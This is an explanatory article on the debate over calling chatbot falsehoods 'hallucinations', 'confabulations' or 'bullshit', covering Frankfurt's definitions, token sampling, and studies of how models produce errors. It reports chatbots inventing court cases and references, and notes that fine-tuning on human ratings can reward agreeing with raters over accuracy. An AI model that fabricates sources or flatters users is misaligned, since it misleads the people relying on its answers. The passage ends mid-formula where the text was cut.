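# Joe Slater's case against calling AI falsehoods "hallucinations" or "confabulations"

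## The words for AI falsehoods and the paper that rejects them

In June 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers then at the University of Glasgow, published "ChatGPT is bullshit" in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are the wrong words for chatbots' false statements. In their view, these words imply that the programs perceive and remember, make falsehoods look like occasional malfunctions, and mislead the people who decide how to use the technology. They propose "bullshit" instead, in a technical sense adapted from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, meaning speech or text produced without concern for whether it is true.

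The falsehoods can be elaborate. In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a brief that cited court cases that did not exist. The three authors use this example in the paper and again in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the version they wrote for general readers in Scientific American. They also describe researchers who asked ChatGPT for evidence behind its claims about biology. It gave them five references with titles that did not exist and identification numbers that belonged to unrelated papers.

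### How a language model produces text

The core of ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To train it, developers feed it large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, have it predict each next token, and adjust it according to whether the prediction was right. The probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens come from this training rather than being entered by hand.

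Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe the prediction step in terms of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each word has a vector that places it in an abstract space, close to words that occur in similar contexts. The program computes another vector for the text so far and uses both kinds of vector to calculate a probability for each candidate next word. They say we can loosely think of these vectors as representing meaning and context, but add that nobody knows what kinds of similarity the dimensions of the space capture, so nobody knows how close the vectors come to representing meaning in the ordinary sense.

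The program then picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and starts again. It does not always pick the likeliest, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays. In the usual formula each candidate token *i* has a score *z*, and at temperature *T* its probability is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" the scores are 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At *T* = 1 the program outputs Canberra 67% of the time, Sydney 24% and Melbourne 9%. At *T* = 2 Canberra drops to 51%. The authors explain, without the formula, that a higher temperature gives more creative, more human-sounding text but also more falsehoods. A low temperature doesn't guarantee truth, because it favours whatever has the highest score. If training had left Sydney with the highest score, a low temperature would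 produce the wrong answer nearly every time.

Slater and his co-authors conclude from this that no step in the procedure compares the text with the world. The output is still true more often than chance would suggest, because human writing is too and because a true sentence is often a likely one. They regard that accuracy as a by-product.

Their description covers the first stage of training. Commercial chatbots also go through fine-tuning, further training to make their answers more useful or accurate, which the 2024 paper barely discusses. In a common form of fine-tuning, people compare answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. The *Scientific American* article describes fine-tuning in one sentence, as human trainers judging whether the outputs are sensible speech. This is too narrow, because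 raters can also reward accuracy, and developers can train a model on mathematics or programming tasks where a computer checks the answer.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made this a central objection in 2025. According to *Output first*, a July 2026 talk by the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, they argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Slater and his two co-authors could partly answer that human raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training on their ratings could produce text that is merely better at looking right. This reply is much weaker where the reward depends on a checked proof or a program that runs.

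Chatbots can also consult a search engine or a database. In 2024 the authors doubted that this helps much, because the LLM writes its query by the same token prediction as everything else and so can write the wrong query or garble the result. Their evidence was from 2023, when connecting ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha brought only moderate gains on simple mathematical questions, so it is a poor guide to current systems. In *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, an undated recording, Slater advises against relying on an LLM for research because "it is not verifying things with the real world". That claim now needs qualifying for chatbots that retrieve pages and quote them.

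### How "hallucination" became the usual word

Researchers on machine translation and automatic summarisation used the word "hallucination" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following months, the word reached new audiences. In February 2023 Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane published a medical-journal article with "artificial hallucinations in ChatGPT" in its title. OpenAI used the word in its technical report on GPT-4 that spring, and in May *The New York Times* ran an explanatory piece on chatbots that hallucinate. By July 2024 the word had appeared in a White House report on public trust in AI research, according to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*.

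"Hallucination" still has no settled definition. LIMSWiki collects several, including "misleading and/or nonsensical factual errors", from two European research groups in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 definition, which Wyatt quotes, is narrower and covers cases "where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Neither definition mentions perception. A defender of the word can therefore argue that it has become a technical term with its own meaning, and the authors have to show that the psychological meaning still does some harm.

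In April 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with something false, without intending to deceive. Others had already used "bullshit". Wyatt lists seven authors or pairs of authors who made the comparison in 2022 and 2023, including Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu. *A computational linguist on "large language models" as "bullshitters"*, a 2023 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes a passage that describes LLMs as "the Platonic ideal of the bullshitter". When Hicks, Humphries and Slater made the comparison in June 2024, they added a set of definitions and an argument that LLMs meet them.

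### Frankfurt on lies and bullshit

On the traditional account of lying, which the authors adopt for their purposes, a liar says something he believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. He therefore has to keep track of the truth, or what he takes to be the truth, to lead people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not keep track of it. Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws* illustrates this with a used-car salesman who would use the same talking points whether or not they were true. Frankfurt thought this attitude a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because the liar at least acknowledges that the truth matters.

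Bullshit in this sense can be true, and the speaker need not be trying to deceive anyone about the subject of the conversation. But Frankfurt seemed to require another kind of deception. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he writes of the bullshitter, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student who has not done the reading wants the class to think he is trying to say something correct about the book.

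The three authors doubt that this condition belongs in the definition, because some of Frankfurt's own examples fail it. Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him when she was ill that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was not trying to mislead him about how much she knew of how such a dog feels. Frankfurt also counted advertising among the classic cases of bullshit, and discussed Marlboro advertisements that present smokers as being as brave as cowboys. Advertisers do not pretend to believe that, and nobody expects them to. Elsewhere Frankfurt defined bullshit by its indifference to how things are, without mentioning deception, and he accepted that there could be more than one kind of bullshit.

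So the authors treat bullshit as a genus with at least two species:

- Bullshit in general is anything that a speaker utters while indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit comes from a speaker who also means to mislead the audience about what he is up to, his "agenda".
- Soft bullshit comes from a speaker who is indifferent to the truth but does not mean to mislead anyone about his agenda.

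The wider definition lets Slater and his co-authors use the word "bullshit" without settling whether ChatGPT has something like an intention to deceive. Anyone who thinks Frankfurt was right to require deception will say that soft bullshit is not bullshit at all, and will want proof of such an intention.

### The argument that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter

The authors argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, which they count as indifference. If it does have intentions, they must be the ones that fit its design, and its designers built it to produce text that people cannot tell from human writing. Its aim is then to be convincing, and accuracy matters only so far as it serves that aim. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

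The authors see that it looks too easy to call ChatGPT a bullshitter just because it has no intention to convey truths. A rock has no such intention either, and it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, itself produces meaningful text and appears to perform speech acts, and that its design makes the text persuasive. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The argument now depends on ChatGPT's function, which is to produce text that reads like someone's attempt to tell the truth, rather than on its lack of intentions alone.

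Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for the version of the argument that attributes intentions to the system. If one infers a system's aims from what its training rewards, and part of that training rewards correct answers, then correctness is arguably one of its aims. Slater and his co-authors can reply that correctness remains subordinate to sounding convincing, but that is an empirical claim about particular models, and a description of next-token prediction cannot settle it.

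They are more tentative about hard bullshit, for which they offer several arguments. One is that a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay does not care whether it is true and wants the reader to think that an attentive person wrote it, which makes the program a "bullshit machine" even if it intends nothing. Another is that developers shaped ChatGPT by a process much like artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection gives a thing purposes that resemble intentions. The authors say ChatGPT's purpose is to pass for a normal conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They claim that people will predict ChatGPT better by attributing to it a wish to seem like a person than a wish to inform.

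"ChatGPT is bullshit" concedes that these routes rely on controversial views about mind and meaning. The argument from selection also poses a problem for the paper's case. If selecting ChatGPT for human-like conversation gives it the purpose of seeming human, selecting it for correct answers should give it the purpose of being correct.

### Corrections, replies and later statements

A formal correction to the paper, published in July 2024, fixed references to section numbers, a garbled sentence about databases, the misspelt name of a cited philosopher, and errors in the bibliography. It did not change the definitions or the argument.

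The *Scientific American* article followed on 17 July, with Slater as first author. Michael Hicks's University of Glasgow page lists it under another title, "ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating'—It's Bullshitting!" The article is simpler than the paper. It leaves out the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, does not discuss "confabulation", and gives more space to who is to blame when a chatbot gets something wrong.

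AI is a sideline for Slater. *Joe Slater* (2024), a short University of Glasgow profile, describes him as a lecturer in moral and political philosophy who works mainly on normative and applied ethics and has recently published on sports fans, abortion, juries and duties to the global poor. Hicks is a philosopher of science and technology, and Humphries lectures in political theory.

None of them has withdrawn the view. In a two-page note, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"*, Slater and Humphries (2025) added the argument that the word is a category error even as a metaphor, because hallucinating, unlike bullshitting, is not an act of communication. In October of that year, Slater (2025) restated the original position in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* and discussed harms that would remain if chatbots stopped inventing things.

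The latest defence is a 2026 reply by all three to an author named Licon, who agrees that LLMs produce bullshit but offered a further explanation in 2025, that their training data contain so much of it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, the three think this is mistaken and that the cause is the process by which LLMs generate text. On that view, an LLM trained only on careful and accurate writing would still be bullshitting. This makes their case depend more on that process, so it becomes more important to know how fine-tuning affects it. Neither Slater's PhilPeople page nor the university's list for Hicks, as it stood on 20 July 2026, includes a reply to Gunkel and Coghlan.

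## Do the words wrongly credit AI with perception and memory?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's first complaint about "hallucination" is that it credits language models with something like senses. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To hallucinate is to have a perceptual experience without actually perceiving the thing.
2. LLMs do not perceive.
3. So they cannot misperceive, and their false statements are not hallucinations.

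"Perceive" is a success term here, like "win", so nobody can perceive a dagger that isn't there. This makes the second premise ambiguous. Macbeth doesn't perceive a dagger in that sense, but he is still hallucinating. To rule out hallucination, the premise has to mean that LLMs have no perceptual experience, accurate or illusory.

In Scientific American, Slater and his co-authors give the example of Macbeth, who is using his eyes in the normal way when he sees a dagger floating towards him. His eyesight usually serves him well because it connects him to the world, but this time it has gone wrong. They argue that ChatGPT has no such connection to lose, because it only ever produces humanlike text. The example combines two separate claims, since one could accept that ChatGPT has nothing like eyesight and still think that its falsehoods are failures of some other, usually reliable capacity.

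The second premise is easy to accept for a program that handles only text. But many chatbots now also take pictures and sound, and one that describes a dog in a photograph of an empty room makes a mistake much more like Macbeth's. Whether this counts as misperceiving depends on whether perception has to be conscious. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, take perceiving to mean becoming consciously aware of a sensory input, and they see no evidence that AI does this. Most experts also seem to doubt that current systems are conscious. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% probability that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024. If any processing of images counts as perception, the premise is false of models that read pictures, but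 an invented court case would still not be a misperception.

### "Confabulation" and the memory premise

Benj Edwards also thought that "hallucination" made the programs sound human, and proposed "confabulation" as a better metaphor. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) quote his reasoning in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. He wrote that when ChatGPT confabulates, it reaches for information that its data set lacks and fills the blanks with plausible-sounding words, much as the brain fills a gap in memory. He admitted that the new word was imperfect too.

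Slater and his co-authors answer that "confabulation" is still a term from human psychology and implies that the program remembers things. They also think it suggests that ChatGPT is generally trying to convey accurate information. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) do use the word that way in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, where they define an LLM's confabulation as a misleading output generated "with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt".

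The claim that LLMs have no memory is weaker than the claim that they have no perception. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* partly supports Slater's case. It finds that humans and LLMs behave alike when they confabulate, since both fill gaps and produce coherent stories, but that the mechanisms differ because LLMs lack episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through. Some newer models can store a few facts about a user between conversations, but that is not episodic memory. However, people also remember facts without remembering how they learned them, and training gives LLMs something comparable, such as the ability to name a capital city without looking it up.

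Training can also give a model something more structured than a list of likely phrases. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. This counts against the remark in Scientific American that there is little reason to connect an LLM's outputs with any internal representation. The claim that "LLMs have no memory" is too strong without qualification, though the experiment doesn't show that the model remembers anything the way a person does.

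A defender of "confabulation" could also choose a definition that does not mention memory. Some psychologists and philosophers use the word for any inaccurate or badly supported story that the teller sincerely believes. That definition avoids the problem about memory but requires the program to have beliefs. The defender could instead redefine the word for machines. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may give the right mutation on one run and a different one on the next. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because they were common in its training data. Neither premise about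 the mind applies to this definition, though "arbitrary error" would mean the same thing.

### Anthropomorphism and the ELIZA effect

Slater and his co-authors also worry that "hallucinate", a verb we normally use of people, may encourage us to think of chatbots as people, whether or not the word is accurate. They connect this with the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human features to computer programs. ELIZA was a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It picked out keywords in what the user typed and replied by simple rules, and its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum had trouble convincing some people that it was not human. The paper's modern example is a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

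According to Pantsar and Fabry, OpenAI acknowledged the same risk in a footnote to its GPT-4 report, noting that "hallucinations" may suggest a human-like system and give people the wrong idea of how the model learns. OpenAI still used the word in the report.

It is less clear how much a change of vocabulary would help. ELIZA's users attributed human qualities to it just from talking to it, without being told that it hallucinated. In the studies that Freire and colleagues review, people attribute more consciousness to LLMs the more familiar they are with them and the more often they use them. Freire and colleagues also report the view of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that ELIZA soon stops seeming like a real speaker in conversation, whereas an LLM does not. If conversation is the main reason people attribute such qualities to AI, renaming its errors would address only a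 small part of the problem.

### Whether a metaphor has to be true

So far the argument shows that LLMs do not literally hallucinate, and hardly anyone says they do. A computer virus isn't alive, but people still learn from the name that the program copies itself and spreads. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that "hallucination" is a metaphor but say it is a bad one. To defend that claim, they have to show that the metaphor carries over the wrong features of human hallucination.

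David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan disagree. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), they defend metaphorical language about chatbots and argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both more apt than Frankfurt's "bullshit". Their view has some merit. Someone who hears that a chatbot hallucinated a court case will understand that the case does not exist, that the chatbot presented it as real, and probably that nobody planned the deception. This is useful to know, and it can all be true even if the chatbot perceives nothing.

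Pantsar and Fabry give the most systematic account of how such metaphors can go wrong. They start from the conceptual metaphor theory of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, on which a metaphor takes things from a familiar "source domain" and maps them on to a "target domain" that we want to understand. When people say that they are "a little rusty today", machines are the source and the mind is the target. Pantsar and Fabry find three problems with "hallucination":

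- The conceptual variability problem is that the source is too unclear. Beyond a basic definition, researchers disagree about what hallucinations are and which experiences count, and accounts vary between cultures and periods.
- The systemic difference problem is that the source and the target are too unlike. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any.
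- The perception-action mismatch problem is that the parts do not line up. Hallucination happens in perception, whereas a chatbot's output is language production, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action.

The variability and difference problems seem to count equally against the mind-as-machine metaphor, which the two philosophers use as an example of a successful one. "Machine" is also a vague word, and a mind is very different from a steam engine. The mismatch problem is more persuasive because it identifies a specific way the word could mislead. The word suggests that something went wrong with what the system took in, when the fault may lie in how it produced its answer. Slater and Humphries made a similar point in 2025 when they objected that hallucinating is not an act of communication.

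That point doesn't apply to "confabulation", because people confabulate by saying things. Pantsar and Fabry rely on variability and difference to argue against this word. They argue that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember, and that people confabulate largely to make sense of themselves and their experiences, which nothing suggests chatbots do.

### The evidence for "confabulation"

Smith and colleagues, whose backgrounds are in psychiatry and public health, describe confabulations as reconstructions shaped by existing knowledge, expectations and context, which the speaker does not recognise as mistaken. This fits LLMs fairly well, since their answers depend on patterns from training and on the wording of the prompt. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination". They also say they are not attributing human traits to the programs and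 only want words that describe the technology more accurately.

Smith and colleagues then take the comparison much further. Because confabulation often accompanies damage to the right side of the brain, they liken LLMs to an unchecked left hemisphere and human reviewers to the missing right one. This turns a modest comparison about filling gaps into a theory of what kind of mind an LLM resembles, which is just what Slater and his co-authors fear from psychological vocabulary. Smith and colleagues also hope that clearer language will build trust and encourage adoption, while the defenders of "bullshit" want people to be wary of relying on the output.

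Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, tried to support the comparison with data. They accept that both words are anthropomorphic, but prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply sensory experience, is less stigmatising for people with mental illness, and also describes something healthy people do when they reconstruct memories. They hypothesised that people who lack information fill the gaps with a coherent story, and that false chatbot answers should therefore read more like stories than true ones do.

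To test this they trained a classifier to tell stories from other text, using Reddit posts that experts had labelled. They took the probability it gave to "story" as a measure of "narrativity", from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. The averages for fully invented and truthful responses were:

| Collection | Who wrote the invented responses | Invented | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
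| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | people and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Invented responses scored higher in all three collections. But the largest gap is in FaithDial, where people wrote the responses, so it isn't direct evidence about LLMs. In HaluEval, the only collection of responses invented by ChatGPT, the gap is 0.017, or about a ninth of a standard deviation.

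The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, counting partly invented responses as invented. They describe it as covering FaithDial and BEGIN, but its 43,842 observations match the size of all three collections together. With narrativity *x*, the estimated probability *p* that a response is invented satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.368 + 0.631x

The association is statistically significant but small. As narrativity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability rises from 66.5% to 67.8%. In a second regression, more story-like responses were also more coherent, but narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence (pseudo-R² of 0.004). Sui and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other, and they say they still need to test whether people benefit from story-like inventions.

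Even a strong result would have shown only that the outputs resemble human confabulation. Slater and his co-authors object to what the word implies about how the outputs are produced, and a narrativity score doesn't measure that.

### Is "bullshit" any less human?

"Bullshitter" is also a word for people. *Hallucinating with AI* reports Gunkel and Coghlan's complaint that those who recommend "bullshit" are still using the anthropomorphic language that many of them want to avoid. Slater and his two co-authors had already offered two possible defences in 2024. One is that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, which a program can have without a mental life. The other is to call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", which they say in *Scientific American* helps reduce the risk of people treating it as human.

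The phrase may well help, but the benefit seems to come from the word "machine", so "confabulation machine" would have the same advantage. The article also doesn't stick to the phrase. Elsewhere it says that ChatGPT "is simply trying to produce humanlike text".

Pantsar and Fabry criticise the other defence. They point out that the definition of soft bullshit mentions the speaker's "agenda", and that the 2024 paper describes ChatGPT as "engaged in the business of" producing utterances. They say a chatbot has no agenda and does not engage in anything the way people do. I think the objection about agendas fails, because soft bullshit requires only that the speaker not intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, and a speaker without an agenda has no such intention.

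The point about engagement is harder to answer. Slater and his co-authors distinguish ChatGPT from a rock by its function, which is to produce text that reads like sincere speech. But a defender of "confabulation" can reply that if a program can be "indifferent" because of how it functions, it can also "fill a gap in memory" for the same reason. Anthropomorphism then counts about equally against "bullshit" and "confabulation", and the choice between them depends on whether getting facts right is part of the model's function.

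### Which description predicts better

Drawing on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, Slater and his co-authors accept describing ChatGPT in human terms and consider which description works best. In Dennett's example, a chess player may do well to suppose that a program "wants" to protect its queen, whatever is going on inside it. If we suppose that ChatGPT hallucinates, we will treat it as a sincere speaker with bad information and try to correct its beliefs or improve its inputs. If we suppose that it is a hard bullshitter, which wants above all to pass for a normal conversational partner, we will expect a fluent answer even when it has nothing to base one on.

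An example from Berberette and colleagues fits the second description. They asked a small model, LLaMA-2 7B, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source. It cited and summarised a paper that does not exist. They call this "source amnesia", which means remembering information but not where it came from. But nothing suggests that the model had taken its description from one particular paper. A speaker who merely wanted to look well informed would have done the same.

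Other errors fit the description less well. If a model repeats a popular misconception every time someone asks, or corrects itself when given a reliable document, we would predict its answers better by treating it as misinformed. So the stance may support different words for different errors. The paper's evidence that better inputs do not help much dates from 2023.

Pantsar and Fabry object that hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead, and that being able to describe ChatGPT as if it had one does not give it one. They also find no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive users about what the program is doing, and add that the developers' intentions would not explain the chatbot's mistakes. Dennett might have been less troubled by the first objection, since he thought there was little more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable when treated as having them. But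 the argument is still in tension with the worry Slater and his co-authors have about anthropomorphism, because it asks people to think of ChatGPT as wanting to seem like a person.

### Doing without the metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry would drop "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", and call the outputs "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They ask what a metaphor adds to these terms. Their case against "confabulation" comes from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the version that *Synthese* published in 2026, they name only hallucinating and bullshitting as the popular metaphors, and reject both.

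Plain words such as "wrong" don't suggest that AI perceives or remembers, but "wrong" covers both a slip in arithmetic and an invented court case. More specific plain words, such as "invented citation", would mostly solve this problem. Freire and colleagues are less strict and would allow psychological terms as shorthand if writers make clear how far the comparison goes. They also discuss Mills and Angell's proposed term "AI mirage", under which the illusion is the user's, who really can misperceive things.

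Slater and his co-authors could accept "factually incorrect" without giving up "bullshit", because they define "bullshit" by how a statement came about, not by whether it is true. They apply the word to ChatGPT's true statements as well as its false ones.

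## Are false outputs malfunctions?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also object that "hallucination" and "confabulation" make a chatbot's falsehoods seem exceptional. Someone who hallucinates a dagger usually sees well, and someone who confabulates has a gap in a memory that otherwise works. People who apply these words to ChatGPT may therefore suppose that it normally reports what it knows and occasionally breaks down. The three argue that nothing unusual happens when ChatGPT produces a falsehood, because it is predicting the next token, as it does when its output is true.

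The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu made much the same complaint in April 2023, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*. They pointed out that in medicine "hallucination" and "confabulation" refer to states that arise when something in the senses or the mind goes wrong. A chatbot that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is, they wrote, "behaving exactly as it was designed to". But they also said that the model guesses when its training data run out. This suggests that it does something else the rest of the time, whereas Slater and his co-authors hold that it always does the same thing.

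Their argument has two premises:

- The same-process premise is that an LLM's true and false statements come from the same process.
- The no-aim premise is that this process does not aim at truth, so a false statement is not a failure.

The argument that false outputs are not malfunctions requires both that the same process produces true and false outputs and that this process does not aim at truth. An archer's hits and misses may come from the same technique, but a miss is still a failure because the archer was aiming at the target.

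### One prompt, two answers

Suppose that a user asks when the lighthouse in Port Ellery, an invented town, opened, and that the right answer is 1871. The model has written "It opened in" and now has to choose a year. To keep things simple, treat each year as one token. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the year whose range contains it:

| Next token | Probability | Range |
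|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 |
| 1874 | 0.30 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| 1817 | 0.15 | 0.85 to 1 |

On one run the system draws the random number 0.31 and writes 1871, which is true, and on the next it draws 0.62 and writes 1874, which is false. Nothing broke between the two runs, and the model, the prompt, the probabilities and the rule for choosing stayed the same. Over many runs, 45% of the answers would be false.

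This example favors the authors' argument because it holds the probabilities fixed, so only the draw differs. If the same model were asked about a famous lighthouse, it might give the right year a probability of 0.99. The draw would work the same way, but the computation that produced the probabilities would differ. So the same-process premise depends partly on whether "process" includes that computation.

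### Disjunctivism and the common-factor view

The authors defend the same-process premise by contrasting LLMs with people. They mention disjunctivism, the theory that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of mental state, even if the person cannot tell them apart. On a common version, a real dagger is part of the experience of seeing it, and a hallucination has no such part. If this is right, human hallucination differs in kind from normal perception, whereas an LLM's falsehoods are the same kind of output as its true statements.

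Many philosophers reject disjunctivism. On the rival common-factor view, the two experiences are the same kind of state, and one counts as seeing because a real dagger caused it in the right way. Human hallucination would then resemble an LLM's falsehood in the respect that was meant to separate them, so the same-process premise would be no reason to drop the word "hallucination".

Slater and his co-authors could still distinguish hallucinations from LLM falsehoods by their causes. Even a common-factor theorist accepts that a hallucination comes about abnormally, without the object that usually produces such an experience. But this distinction holds only if an LLM's falsehoods never come about abnormally, which depends on what happens inside the model.

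Disjunctivism doesn't help the case against "confabulation", which concerns memory. Slater and his co-authors object that this word implies ChatGPT fills gaps only when its answer is false, whereas it predicts tokens whether the answer is true or false. But if healthy people also reconstruct their memories, as some defenders of the word say, then the same process produces both true and false memories too.

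### What happens inside the model

A description of how a model was trained does not show what process it uses to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers do not understand most of these strategies. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a model produces true and false answers differently.

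Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by what happens when they ask again. They put each question in up to 30 different wordings, with several instructions and five settings for choosing tokens, without adding any hints. Then they label the original error:

- It is a "semantic illusion" if any version of the question gets the right answer. The name comes from experiments in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, though they know it was Noah.
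- It is "expressed uncertainty" if no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an admission of doubt. They do not count this as hallucination.
- It is a "confabulation" if every version gets a confident wrong answer.

They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions without access to outside sources. With ten wordings per question, the wrong answers divided as follows:

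| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ask for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Include one that invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

A semantic illusion looks like a slip, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by a malfunction, because the model can produce the right answer but did not. For the typical semantic illusion, though, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama only 13%, so the wrong answer was the usual one. Some of the right answers may also have been luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten independent tries will succeed at least once 40% of the time. The answer "1874" in the lighthouse example would also count as a semantic illusion, though nothing went wrong in producing it.

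The labels describe behaviour, and Kim and colleagues warn that testing more wordings can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion. Still, the distinction predicts how often some methods correct an error. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, seven of which rely on signs of uncertainty. Of the errors these seven caught, they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. Among the seven, methods that read the model's internal activity caught more confabulations than those that relied on doubts expressed in the text. This suggests that a confident falsehood can leave a trace inside the model that does not show in its wording. But the comparison counts errors caught, so it does not establish how well the internal signals separate false answers from true ones.

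Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. When a question is about something the model has learned, other internal features suppress that circuit and the model answers. The suppression can also happen when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants, and the model then makes something up.

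The researchers also intervened in the mechanism, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. They asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had invented, and it declined to answer. After they injected signals that suggested familiarity with the name, it began to hallucinate.

This is strong evidence against the same-process premise. A mechanism that normally holds back unsupported answers failed to do so, and it is natural to call that failure a malfunction. The evidence also fits Bergstrom and Ogbunu's remark that the model guesses when its data run out.

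Slater and his co-authors could reply that the suppressed circuit is just one more step in predicting the next token. That is true, but a broken clock obeys the same physical laws as a working one. If "process" covers everything an LLM does, the premise cannot show that nothing went wrong. If it means something more specific, the premise seems false for at least some errors. It may still be true for others, since a model that learned a popular misconception from its training data could repeat it just as it repeats a fact, without any misfire.

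### Does the process aim at truth?

The premise that a model does not aim at truth is most plausible for one that has only learned to predict text. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan object that fine-tuned models appear to track truth. Slater and his co-authors had already accepted that ChatGPT sometimes does so, but only indirectly and incidentally.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that a model can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

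A compass next to a lump of iron points the wrong way, although its needle responds to magnetism as it always does. The compass has failed at what people use it for, even though it has no aims of its own and no part of it has broken. An LLM's false answer could be a failure in the same sense if giving true answers is part of the model's function.

Whether accuracy is part of a model's function depends on its training. A compass maker uses a magnetised needle because it points north. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for answers checked as correct is selecting for truth, so the resulting accuracy is not accidental. Training on human ratings is less clear-cut. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so this kind of fine-tuning can reward agreement over accuracy, which helps Slater and his co-authors' case.

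Routledge also argues that indifference to truth is not enough for bullshit, because Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, does not care whether the lines are true but is not bullshitting. The authors have a fair answer to this example, since people take a chatbot's answers as sincere statements of fact, unlike an actor's lines.

### Why models guess

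Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation of why next-token training produces falsehoods. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the easier task, because one can accept the answers to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If *V* is the number of valid responses to a question and *E* the number of plausible wrong ones, then

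error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ

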